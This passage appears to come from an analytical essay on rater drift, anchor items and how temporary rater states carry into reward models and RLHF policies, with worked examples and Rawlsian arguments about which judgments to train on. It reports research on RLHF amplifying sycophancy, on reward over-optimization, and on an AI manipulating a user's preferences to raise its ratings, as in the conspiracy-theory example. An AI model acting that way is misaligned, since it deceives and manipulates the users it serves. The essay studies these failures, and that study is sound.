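| What has changed | New items | Anchor items |
|---|---|---|
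| Nothing | 50 → 50 | 50 → 50 |
| The rater has become stricter | 50 → 60 | 50 → 60 |
| The material has become more harmful | 50 → 60 | 50 → 50 |
| The material has become more harmful and the rater more lenient | 50 → 50 | 50 → 40 |

Without the anchors, the second and third rows would look identical, and the last would seem to show no change. The change in the material is the change in scores for new items minus the change for anchors. In the last row this is 0 − (−10), or 10 points.

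The subtraction assumes that a rater's drift affects new items and anchors equally. The anchors therefore need to cover the same topics and the same range of difficulty as the rest of the work. Attention checks are a poor substitute because they are deliberately easy. In the hate-speech experiment, all 22 annotators labeled every check correctly, but when they labeled other items a second time, they gave the same label only about three quarters of the time.

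More anchors give a more precise estimate of drift. Suppose the change in one rater's score varies from anchor to anchor with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 25 anchors, the average change has a standard error of 20/√25, or 4 points, so the rater would have to drift by about 8 points before the drift was clearly more than noise. For 40 such raters who vary independently, the standard error of the group's average change on those anchors is 4/√40, or about 0.6 points. Anchors can therefore reveal a small shift shared by the whole group long before they can identify which individuals have drifted.

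Anchors can't show why raters changed, since fatigue, new standards and revised guidelines would all affect the scores. New raters can help narrow down the cause by scoring the anchors under the current guidelines. If people hired in the sixth week give the same scores as the original group gave at the start, the original raters have probably drifted. If their scores match the original group's current ones, the revised guidelines or events outside the project are more likely to be responsible. Raters may also start to recognize the anchors and repeat their old scores from memory, which would hide a real change. Replacing a few anchors at a time reduces this risk, as long as enough old ones remain to compare scores from week to week.

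Changes in a rater's overall harshness affect choices between two answers less than they affect scores. If a rater becomes ten points harsher about everything, both answers lose ten points and the rater still prefers the same one. The choice can change when the rater starts to weigh something differently, such as length or politeness. Anchors for pairwise comparisons should therefore be fixed pairs of answers, including some that are close in quality but differ in length or tone.

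### When drift looks like an intervention

A warning's effect can seem to fade when it has lasted. Suppose that raters give long answers an average score of 60, and that a warning about length lowers this to 52. Over the next six weeks, everyone on the project becomes six points more generous, so the warned raters now give long answers 58, and raters who never saw the warning give them 66. The warning still lowers scores by eight points, but a developer who compares the warned raters only with their own earlier scores will conclude that three quarters of the effect has disappeared.

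It is just as easy to see a lasting effect where there is none. Suppose the warning wears off completely, but all raters become eight points stricter about long answers as they gain experience. After six weeks, the warned raters and the control group both give long answers 52, so the warning no longer has any effect. Someone who looked only at the warned raters would think the effect had lasted, because their score is still 52.

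A randomly assigned control group would prevent both mistakes if both groups rate the same material. Anchor items alone would prevent neither, because drift changes their scores too.

The gap between the groups can also shrink because the control group learns about length bias, even if the warned raters have forgotten nothing. Warned raters might mention the bias in a shared chat room, or the developer might add the same advice to everyone's guidelines. Unwarned raters might also notice for themselves that many long answers are padded.

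When the gap between warned raters and a control group closes, anchors can show whether the warned raters forgot the warning or the control group caught up. Suppose the warned raters scored the long anchor answers at 52 after the warning and the control group scored them at 60. If both groups score them at 60 six weeks later, the warned raters have gone back to their old way of judging. If both score them at 52, the control group has come to judge as the warned raters do, and the warning mainly made its readers change sooner.

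## How a temporary state enters a trained model

A rater's bad mood may be gone by the next morning, but the labels from that session stay in the dataset. The developer may train a reward model on them weeks later, usually with no record of how the rater felt, so a temporary effect on the rater can have a lasting effect on the model.

### From a shifted choice to a shifted model

Suppose raters compare a comforting reply with a practical one and choose the comforting reply half the time. In a low mood, the same raters choose it 65 percent of the time. If they make a fifth of their labels in that mood, the comforting reply's share of all choices is

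0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.53.

The average shift in raters' choice probability is f × δ, where f is the share of labels they make in the altered state and δ is the shift while that state lasts. If f is 0.2 and δ is 0.15, the average shift is 0.03.

The formula does not include the number of labels, so collecting more of them under the same conditions does not remove the bias. The standard error of the observed share falls from about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 independent labels to about 0.16 with 100,000, but the estimate still centers on 53 percent instead of the correct 50.

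If raters choose answer A over answer B in a share p of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model fits best when A's score minus B's score is log(p / (1 − p)). That gap is 0 when p is 0.50 and about 0.12 when p is 0.53. A real reward model has to fit many pairs at once, so it would match this gap only approximately.

The next step can enlarge the shift. With the usual penalty of β × KL for moving away from the starting model, the ideal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

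original probability × exp(score / β).

An extra 0.12 in the score gap therefore multiplies the odds that the model gives the comforting reply rather than the practical one by exp(0.12/β). If β is 0.1, the factor is about 3.3. A model that had given the two replies equally often would now give the comforting one 77 percent of the time, a shift of 27 percentage points, compared with 3 for the raters.

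With β at 1, the model would choose the comforting reply 53 percent of the time, just as the raters did. A smaller β exaggerates every preference in the scores, whether it comes from a mood or a considered judgment. Real training only approximates the ideal policy, so the factor of 3.3 illustrates the mechanism and does not predict the effect on a particular chatbot.

The change in the score gap also depends on the starting choice share. Moving the share from 90 to 93 percent changes the gap by 0.39, over three times as much as moving it from 50 to 53 percent. But raters who nearly all agree probably have clearer reasons for their choice, so a mood should shift them less.

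### When many raters share the same state

Raters who work for the same vendor may have the same schedule, instructions and stream of upsetting material, so their moods may rise and fall together. Survey statisticians describe the cost of such clustering with the design effect,

1 + (n − 1) × ρ,

where n is the number of people in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between answers within a cluster. Take 1,000 raters in five clusters of 200, each giving one label, with a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1, or 20.9, so the 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

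The average shift is still 3 points, because it depends only on f and δ. But correlation raises the standard error from 1.6 to about 7.2 points, which makes the shift much harder to detect.

These values are illustrative, and nobody has directly measured the correlation among people who compare AI outputs. They come from a hypothesis researchers proposed in 2026 about raters under sustained strain. It holds that distressed raters come to favor replies that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate them unconditionally and delay suggesting other help. The evidence for strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling, and the researchers do not claim to have observed the effect in preference raters.

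They make five predictions. Raters' preference for unconditional validation should grow as they see more disturbing material. The trained models should show such validation mostly in replies about distress, loneliness or loss. Models trained by groups of raters working under different conditions should differ most on emotional prompts. Affected models should validate distressed users more and redirect them less. When someone mentions suicidal thoughts, these models should also tend to engage supportively rather than give a stock refusal.

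The hypothesis would be weaker if labels stayed stable over time after researchers accounted for topic, model version and guideline changes, or if raters showed no drift within sessions. Only the prediction about raters tests the cause directly, and checking it requires data that companies keep private. A company that deliberately trained a warm chatbot could produce the other four patterns without any distressed raters.

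### An intervention that fades during the session

The strain in that hypothesis builds up over time, whereas the effect of a film clip or warning should be strongest at the start and then fade. The following example is an illustration, not a result from an experiment. An intervention raises the probability of choosing one kind of answer from 50 to 65 percent, and the effect halves every hour. Raters work at a steady pace for four hours. The average effect over the session, as a share of the initial one, is

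(1 − 0.5⁴) / (4 × ln 2) = 0.34.

The shift starts at 15 points and averages about 5 over the session. By the end, the effect on the rater is less than 1 point, so a test then would probably not detect it, but the dataset still contains the average shift.

The effect on the model depends on which labels the developer uses. The last column again assumes the ideal policy with β at 0.1.

| Labels used for training | Average shift in choices | Change in score gap | Factor by which the policy's odds change |
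|---|---|---|---|
| First hour only | 10.8 points | 0.44 | 81 |
| Whole four-hour session | 5.1 points | 0.20 | 7.7 |
| That session plus an equally long one without the intervention | 2.5 points | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| Later sessions only, without the intervention | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The factor of 81 shows how sensitive the ideal policy is when the penalty is weak. The order of the rows is more informative than the exact values. Later batches dilute the effect but do not remove it, even if every rater returned to normal long ago.

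If the intervention is a useful warning, the developer wants to preserve the shift. Keeping only the labels from the first hour would do this, but it would leave a quarter of the labels and so double the standard error. Repeating the warning every hour would hold the average shift at 10.8 points throughout the session, if each repetition restored the full effect.

The one-hour half-life is an assumption. The studies of implicit bias could not show how quickly effects declined within a day, and about half of the inoculation text's effect remained after eight days. With a half-life of eight days, the effect would hardly fade in four hours, and the whole-session labels would show nearly the full 15-point shift.

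### Why random errors do less damage

Suppose raters would choose answer A over answer B 80 percent of the time, but a software fault swaps a random fifth of the labels. A's share falls to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 percent. The score gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75, but A still scores higher. Random swaps at this rate move each answer's share closer to 50 percent but never across it. A shift toward one answer can change which answer scores higher, for example by raising an answer's share from 48 to 51 percent.

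In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) randomly swapped labels in a public preference dataset before training reward models on it. Swapping about 16 percent of the labels halved a small model's average score gap between preferred and rejected answers. Halving the gap for a larger model took about 33 percent. The models' accuracy at picking the preferred answer changed far less. Swapping 10 percent of labels lowered it by 0.9 percentage points, a drop that a developer could easily miss.

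More data can also compensate for random errors. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. In one version, they sampled the labels from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which made 33.6 percent of them differ from the large model's preference. The best achievable quality still grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as with perfect labels, although the fit was slightly looser.

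That result does not apply to a mood that many raters share, because the errors in the random labels were independent and the labels still favored the better answer on average.

Random labeling errors can give a model a systematic bias. When Wu swapped half of the labels, leaving no information about which answer was better, the smaller model's scores correlated with answer length at 0.39, up from 0.16 with the original labels. Without informative labels, the model apparently relied more on this superficial feature. Noisy labels could therefore partly undo the benefit of warning raters about length.

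The effect of wrong labels also depends on which ones are wrong. Wu compared swapping the labels on the 30 percent of pairs with the largest score gaps with swapping them on the 30 percent with the smallest. The models kept most of what they had learned when the large-gap labels were wrong, but lost nearly all of it when the small-gap labels were. Temporary states should have the most influence on small-gap pairs, where raters find the two answers about equally good. But Wu reversed every label in that group, and a mood would change only some of them, so the experiment probably overstates the damage a mood would do.

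*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) examines errors whose probability depends on features of the answers, including their length. Popular methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, lost performance quickly as these errors became more common. Even in this study, researchers created the errors artificially.

Tests of "systematic" noise do not always include a bias in one direction. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which trains reward models on graded preferences, the systematic errors move a label one step up or down with equal probability. These errors represent raters who misjudge how strong a preference is, and they mostly cancel out. The test therefore does not cover an intervention that makes every rater slightly harsher on long answers.

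### How a small tilt in the labels grows

The best-studied directional bias is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with the user's mistaken beliefs. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when raters' preference for agreement would make a chatbot more sycophantic. When raters choose between an answer that agrees with the mistake and one that corrects it, the average log odds of their choices may favor agreement. If so, an accurately fitted reward model gives agreeing answers higher scores on average, and training the chatbot to score higher makes it agree more, at least when the training is mild.

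The average log odds can favor one kind of answer even when raters choose the other kind more often. Suppose raters choose agreement over correction 55 percent of the time on nine pairs, but only 10 percent of the time on a tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous. The log odds of choosing agreement are 0.20 on each of the nine pairs and −2.20 on the tenth, so the average is about −0.04. The reward model would slightly favor correction, although raters preferred agreement on nine of the ten pairs. A mood that made raters less alarmed by the dangerous answer could make the average positive without affecting the other nine pairs.

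Shapira and colleagues then checked existing reward models. For each question containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them all. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Next, they had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest (best-of-N). Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher and reduced it on the others. The experiment supports the theory's account of how training uses a tilted reward, but it does not show that the tilt came from raters.

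*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models with part of the data used to train them. In that data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4 percent of the time. That bias is about as large as the one a fading intervention leaves in the example above. The team then added jargon to answers, changing as little else as possible, and had people and four reward models choose between the versions. The reward models disagreed with the human majority in more than half of these comparisons, mostly because they favored jargon more than people did.

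A small tilt in the training data may therefore have become a strong preference in the models. The evidence is correlational, since nobody trained the same models on data without the tilt. People's choices between the rewritten answers also may not match their preferences in ordinary text, where jargon often comes with other differences. The result for lists was less worrying because the reward models' preference for them was close to people's, even though the training data favored answers with lists more strongly, at 65.5 percent.

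*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) argues, in discussing sycophancy, that models are most likely to pick up an error when a simple rule predicts it. "Prefer the answer that agrees" is one such rule, and it explains many labels. By this reasoning, a model should more easily learn the effect of a mood that makes raters favor comforting words than of one that only makes them careless. An effect that varies from rater to rater would leave no simple pattern to learn.

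Developers can correct some biases after collecting the labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models further on examples in which the answer with the unwanted feature ranked lower. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent on average, but rose slightly for lists and sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues derived a penalty for agreement that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. Both methods require the developer to know which feature the raters overvalued. If a temporary state affected a vendor's raters and nobody recorded it, the developer has no obvious feature to penalize.

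### Training too hard on imperfect scores

A reward model can become a less accurate measure of answer quality as the policy learns to exploit it. In over-optimization, the policy's score keeps rising after the quality of its answers has leveled off or begun to fall. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues that used a separate reward model in place of human judges. Measured quality rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point.

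Aouad and colleagues estimate how far a developer can move the policy before this becomes a risk. In their theory, the safe distance, measured by KL divergence, grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Increasing the dataset from 600 to 300,000 comparisons makes it 500 times larger but only roughly doubles the logarithm, from 6.4 to 12.6. In their experiments, they selected among existing answers or reweighted them without retraining a language model, and they say the result still needs testing with human preferences.

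The advice to train harder on larger datasets is less safe when raters share a bias. The theory assumes that, apart from random noise, labels reflect what people really want. If a mood has shifted all the raters, training harder moves the policy further toward what they preferred while the mood lasted, even with a larger dataset.

A developer cannot tell from a reward model's scores alone that its training labels were faulty. Wu used the reward models trained on swapped labels to pick the best of up to 64 answers. When half the labels were swapped, the chosen answers were no better than random picks, according to a reward model trained on the original labels. The faulty model's scores for its chosen answers still rose as the number of candidates increased. This has to happen on average, even if the scores are meaningless, because the highest of 64 scores will usually exceed the highest of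 four.

Testing the reward model on labels it has not seen will not reveal the problem either if those labels come from the same sessions, because they would contain the same shift and the model could predict them well. A better test measures how much the model's accuracy drops on labels collected later, without the intervention, and compares that with the drop for a control group. Accuracy may drop somewhat even without an intervention, as it did for the least stable participants in the kidney studies.

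Asking raters to review their old labels is less dependable. Wu had 50 people choose between chatbot answers, then sometimes presented the answer they had rejected as their choice. Participants noticed only 9 percent of these swaps, and some defended the answer they had rejected. They may have trusted the website more than their memory, but a developer who asked raters to confirm month-old labels could get the same kind of agreement.

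If the developer uses the finished model to judge answers that help to train the next one, the new model may learn the same shifted preference, even if no human rater is involved.

### Comparing models trained on different raters' labels

The most direct test would be to train one model on labels from raters who received an intervention and another on labels from raters who did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did this with the van game. They learned a scoring rule from each group's labels, computed the driving that the rule would produce, and scored that driving with the game's real points. They called driving near-optimal if it achieved more than 90 percent of the possible improvement over random moves.

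When raters could see the number that described each drive, labels from both influenced groups led to near-optimal driving more often than the control group's labels did, except with the largest training set, where the partial return group only matched the control group. Training raters on regret helped, but training them on partial return made the results worse. An intervention on raters can therefore affect a trained system, and it can do harm even when the raters follow it well.

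Nobody retested these raters, so the experiment cannot show whether the difference between the learned rules outlasted the difference between the raters. No published study appears to have made the same comparison with a language model.

Researchers could randomly assign raters at each vendor's site to see either a warning or a neutral page. Both groups would label the same pairs, and each group's labels would train a separate reward model and policy. Because each site would have raters in both groups, conditions shared by everyone at a site would largely cancel out of the comparison. Detecting a 3-percentage-point difference in choices with 80 percent probability would take about 4,400 independent labels per group. The researchers would also need to repeat the training several times for each group, since two models can differ by chance even when trained on the same labels.

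A month later, all the raters would label again without the warning. If the two groups then made the same choices but the models trained on their earlier labels still behaved differently, the warning's effect would have lasted in the models after wearing off in the raters.

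## Whether a short-lived judgment can be the right one to learn from

If a model trained on raters' labels can retain the effect of a warning that the raters have forgotten, one might object to using those labels at all.

1. A model should learn only judgments that its raters would stand by.
2. Raters would not stand by a judgment that disappears within a day.
3. Developers should therefore not train on labels from an intervention that fades.

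The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but each of them is true of some labels and false of others.

### Why stability seems to matter

The work of the philosopher John Rawls supports the second premise. *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951) looks for moral principles that would match the verdicts of reasonable, well-informed people. Rawls called the verdicts he would use considered judgments and set seven conditions for them. For example, the person must have nothing to gain from the decision, know the facts and feel certain. The verdict must also be stable. If competent people decide similar cases one way one day and another way the next, Rawls counts none of those verdicts, because he thinks it unreasonable to be confident in a judgment when competent people disagree about it.

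Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong apply the same reasoning to one person. Someone who gives incompatible verdicts on the same act is disagreeing with themselves, and at least one verdict must be wrong. We can't trust either verdict without an independent way to tell which is wrong, such as knowing that the person made one of them in circumstances known to distort judgment.

If a rater rejects a padded answer on Monday, just after a warning, and prefers it on Friday, Rawls's condition excludes both labels, so it gives the developer no reason to throw out Monday's label and keep Friday's. Applied strictly, the condition would also exclude many hard comparisons that no intervention had affected, since people often change their answers to those anyway.

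Stability also matters less for some questions than for others. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that nobody criticizes a diner for ordering pasta one day and pizza the next, but people expect someone who changes their mind overnight about capital punishment to have a reason. Many choices between chatbot answers, such as whether a recipe should come as a list, are more like the diner's. Simon questions whether preferences formed during one decision should last, because they would constrain people's later choices.

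### When the judgment that faded was better

Suppose the rater marks the longer answer down on Monday because she notices that it makes the same point three times, but prefers it on Friday. She may have decided that the repetition helps a nervous reader, and so rejected her earlier judgment. Or she may not have thought of the warning. If a reminder would bring her back to Monday's judgment, it seems wrong to conclude that she doesn't stand by it. The two labels alone can't show whether she changed her mind or didn't think of the warning.

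A mood can fade as quickly as the effect of a warning, but a rater who learns that a film clip lifted her mood and made her scores more generous will probably want to discount them. Learning that a warning made her notice repetition gives her no reason to do so, provided the repetition was really there.

People also judge better in some short-lived states than in the states that follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that Rawls later defined considered judgments as those people make when they have the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide correctly. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* lists being upset, frightened, tired or intoxicated among the conditions that make distorted judgments more likely. A rater who compares two replies to a suicidal user at nine in the morning, with time to read both to the end, is in a better position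 to judge than the same rater eight hours later. The rater is likely to be more tired by then, which is a reason to prefer the morning label if the two differ.

Rawls also required less stability in his later work. According to Rechnitzer and Schmidt's *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough* (2022), he required people to be calm and impartial, and either to feel some confidence in the judgment or to be able to keep it constant for a time.

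Even the requirement of calm is debatable. *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), a handout from a Harvard philosophy seminar, raises the possibility that moral outrage tracks serious wrongs more accurately than a calm mood does. Rechnitzer and Schmidt would not filter judgments at all, because they worry that filtering discards valuable ones and think people can correct distorted ones later, while working out which principles and judgments fit together.

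Training a reward model includes no such reflection, so a bad label usually stays in the dataset. A developer who wants to follow Rechnitzer and Schmidt could keep the labels but record the conditions in which raters made them, so that someone can reconsider the labels later.

The fact that a judgment lasts doesn't show that it is good, either. *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* cites contradictory findings, in which preferences that people constructed on the spot lasted for years or faded within minutes. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018), in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, argue that constructing a preference is not in itself irrational, and that what matters is whether people do it reasonably. How a rater reached a judgment is therefore better evidence of its quality than how long it lasted.

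A judgment that comes and goes can also carry information. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an annotator who chooses answer A over answer B in 75 percent of contexts. They regard this as a weak preference that developers can defensibly train on. But an intervention puts every session into the same context, and if the annotator always chooses A in that context, the weak preference will look like a strong one.

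### Labels as measurements

The first premise is false when a label serves as a measurement, because the intervention then only has to work while the rater is labeling. For example, a rater with a checklist may spot an invented court case in a chatbot's answer, then miss it a week later without the checklist. The label "contains an invented case" is still correct, and the developer should use it even if the rater would no longer give it.

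Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues similarly suggest that human judgments in RLHF are more like survey measurements than observations of stable preferences. They add that even with a perfect description of how people choose, researchers might still want raters to follow a different rule that made learning easier. On this view, a model needs to learn the rater's goal, and the rater doesn't have to endorse each choice that helps reveal it.

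The comparison with glasses has a weakness, though. An optician tests glasses on a chart whose letters are already known. A developer can often check factual answers in a similar way, for instance by looking up the court case, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could do so for the van game because they had set the points themselves. But nobody has an independent way to check whether a reply to a grieving widow is too blunt. If only the warned raters think it is, the developer can't use their answer to prove that the warning improved their judgment.

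To avoid this kind of circularity, Rawls's last condition excludes verdicts that people reach by consciously applying a moral principle, because those verdicts can't fairly test the principle. Similarly, if raters have just read "prefer the gentler reply", their labels are no evidence that gentler replies are better.

The developer could partly check an intervention by asking bereaved people how such replies affected them, or by seeing whether warned raters contradict themselves when the wording changes. These checks would expose some bad interventions, but raters who consistently prefer gentleness to candor could pass them all. So accuracy can replace endorsement for factual labels, while the first premise still largely holds for many moral and stylistic ones.

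### Legitimate and arbitrary changes

Keswani and colleagues call a change in judgment legitimate if it comes from reflection, further experience or new values, and arbitrary if it comes from something like fatigue or a lapse of attention. They argue that AI systems should follow legitimate changes and ignore arbitrary ones.

It is often hard to tell whether people are learning or wavering, as with the participants in the kidney study who simplified their rules. Existing methods for handling change assume that the developer already knows. Some give the latest choices more weight, which suits people who are learning, and others treat inconsistent choices as noise, which suits people who are wavering. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which is happening and that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons.

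The idea that practice improves preferences comes partly from consumer research. *Constructing stable preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) describes a common view that people construct preferences when a type of product is new to them and develop more stable ones with experience. That view favors later judgments, but only if the rater has had relevant practice in between. Someone who reads a warning, spends a month on vacation and returns to their old way of rating hasn't formed a better preference. Practice can also entrench any way of judging that raters repeat, including one that an intervention gave them.

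*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) divides the causes of preference change more finely, into adaptation, drift, learning, reflection and volition. Learning is the easiest to deal with, because a developer can aim for what people would prefer if they were better informed. An accurate warning about length mostly informs raters, so this approach would support using the labels they give after the warning. The approach helps less when fully informed people come to value something different, as when a training module persuades them that privacy matters more than a complete answer. The developer then has to decide which changes in values are legitimate.

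### Preferences that an AI can influence

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show why relying on a rater's latest judgment is risky when an AI can influence the person whose preferences it serves. In their model, how someone evaluates the AI's actions depends on a cognitive state that those actions can change.

In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who rates this at −100 at first but at +100 once he believes them. An AI that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them loses 100 points on the first exposure, regains them on the second and comes out ahead on the third. Over three or more steps, its best strategy is therefore to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and he will approve of the result.

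Relying on Bob's first ratings causes a different problem. If he already believes the theories when the developer collects his ratings, the AI will keep showing him those theories even if he later has doubts. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences an AI should satisfy, and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical.

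One of the eight notions of alignment evaluates everything from a single privileged state of the person. A developer who trains only on labels from warned raters does much the same. Carroll and colleagues stress that the choice of state is a value judgment and can't be derived from the mathematics. Influencing Bob can seem desirable if the numbers stay the same but the story changes, for example to one in which the AI helps him appreciate difficult music.

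Their most cautious option allows only actions that the person would consider at least as good as having no AI, in every state they could be in. The equivalent for rating would be to keep only the labels that people give both with and without the intervention. That would be safe, but it would discard every comparison where the intervention changed the label, so there would be little point in intervening.

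### Who chooses the state

The developer usually chooses what state the raters are in. Suppose a chatbot user asks whether to leave a secure job to become a painter. One group of raters first reads a page about respecting people's right to run their own lives, and another reads a page about protecting people from expensive mistakes. The first group picks the encouraging answer 90 percent of the time, and the second picks the cautious answer 90 percent of the time. If both groups reread their page before a retest, they give the same labels again. Each dataset looks reliable on its own, but one would train a chatbot to encourage the user and the other would train it to advise caution.

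Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues produced a real conflict of this kind when they trained two groups of raters to follow rules that sometimes favor opposite drives. They had a true scoring for driving, so they could check which labels led to better driving, but a developer has no such scoring for career advice.

Developers could choose interventions the way Rawls chooses competent judges. He selects them for qualities that help people come to know things, such as knowledge of the facts and willingness to reconsider, and not for the verdicts they give. Rest and enough time to read help with nearly any question without favoring an answer, whereas a page praising independence clearly favors one. A warning about length falls in between, because it pushes raters in one direction, but a developer can justify it by checking how much of the extra text is padding. By this standard, the worst practice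 would be to try several interventions and keep the one whose labels match what the company already wanted.

The safeguard has limits, since even a page of accurate facts can favor one answer through what it leaves out.

### Asking raters which answer they endorse

A developer can test whether raters would stand by the labels they gave after an intervention. Suppose 100 raters compare the same 30 pairs of answers twice, a few weeks apart, once after a warning about length and once without it. Half get the warning the first time and half the second. They write a sentence explaining each choice. A month later, they return to the pairs they labeled differently the second time. They see both labels and explanations in random order, without being told which followed the warning, and say which label they endorse.

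The explanations are essential. One label always favors answer A and the other favors answer B, so raters who saw only the labels would be comparing the same pair a third time.

Some labels would have changed without any warning, so another 100 raters go through the same procedure but never see it. Suppose they change 600 of their 3,000 labels, while the first group changes 900. The warning then caused about 300 changes, assuming that it didn't also prevent some of the random ones. Suppose also that the first group endorses the warned label in 540 of the 900 cases, or 60 percent. In the 600 cases that would have happened anyway, raters should endorse the warned label about half the time, or 300 times. The endorsement rate for the changes that the warning caused is therefore

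(540 − 300) / (900 − 600) = 240/300 = 80 percent.

If the raters had endorsed the warned label only 360 times, the rate would be 60/300, or 20 percent. The estimate needs a large sample, because an error of one percentage point in the overall figure becomes an error of three points in the rate.

A rate of 80 percent would suggest that raters had mostly forgotten the warning without rejecting it, so the second premise would be false for most of these labels. At 20 percent, the premise would be largely right, and the developer would have a good reason to discard the labels. A rate near 50 percent could mean that raters are divided or that they don't care. Letting them answer "either would do" would help distinguish these two cases.

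The explanations could reveal which label followed the warning. A rater who reads "too much padding" may guess that it did and endorse that label to please the developer. Asking raters to guess which session each label came from, and looking separately at those who guessed wrong, would show how much this affects their endorsements.

Even without that problem, a rater's later endorsement doesn't make a label correct. A month later, the rater is in another state, perhaps a tired one, and may prefer a well-written explanation to a true one. For factual questions, it is better to check the label against the facts.

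Later endorsement can also result from the influence it is supposed to assess. Carroll and colleagues imagine a woman who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant instead soothes her worries about her health, and she ends up content with fast food and happy with the assistant. Raters who see the same warning every day for six weeks may similarly come to endorse it. Testing people who have seen the warning only once would reduce this risk. The developer could also ask people who have never seen the warning to choose between the explanations.

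Opposite interventions could both pass the test. The raters who read about independence might endorse their encouraging answers 80 percent of the time, and those who read about expensive mistakes might endorse their cautious ones just as often. The developer would still have to decide what the chatbot should tell the would-be painter.
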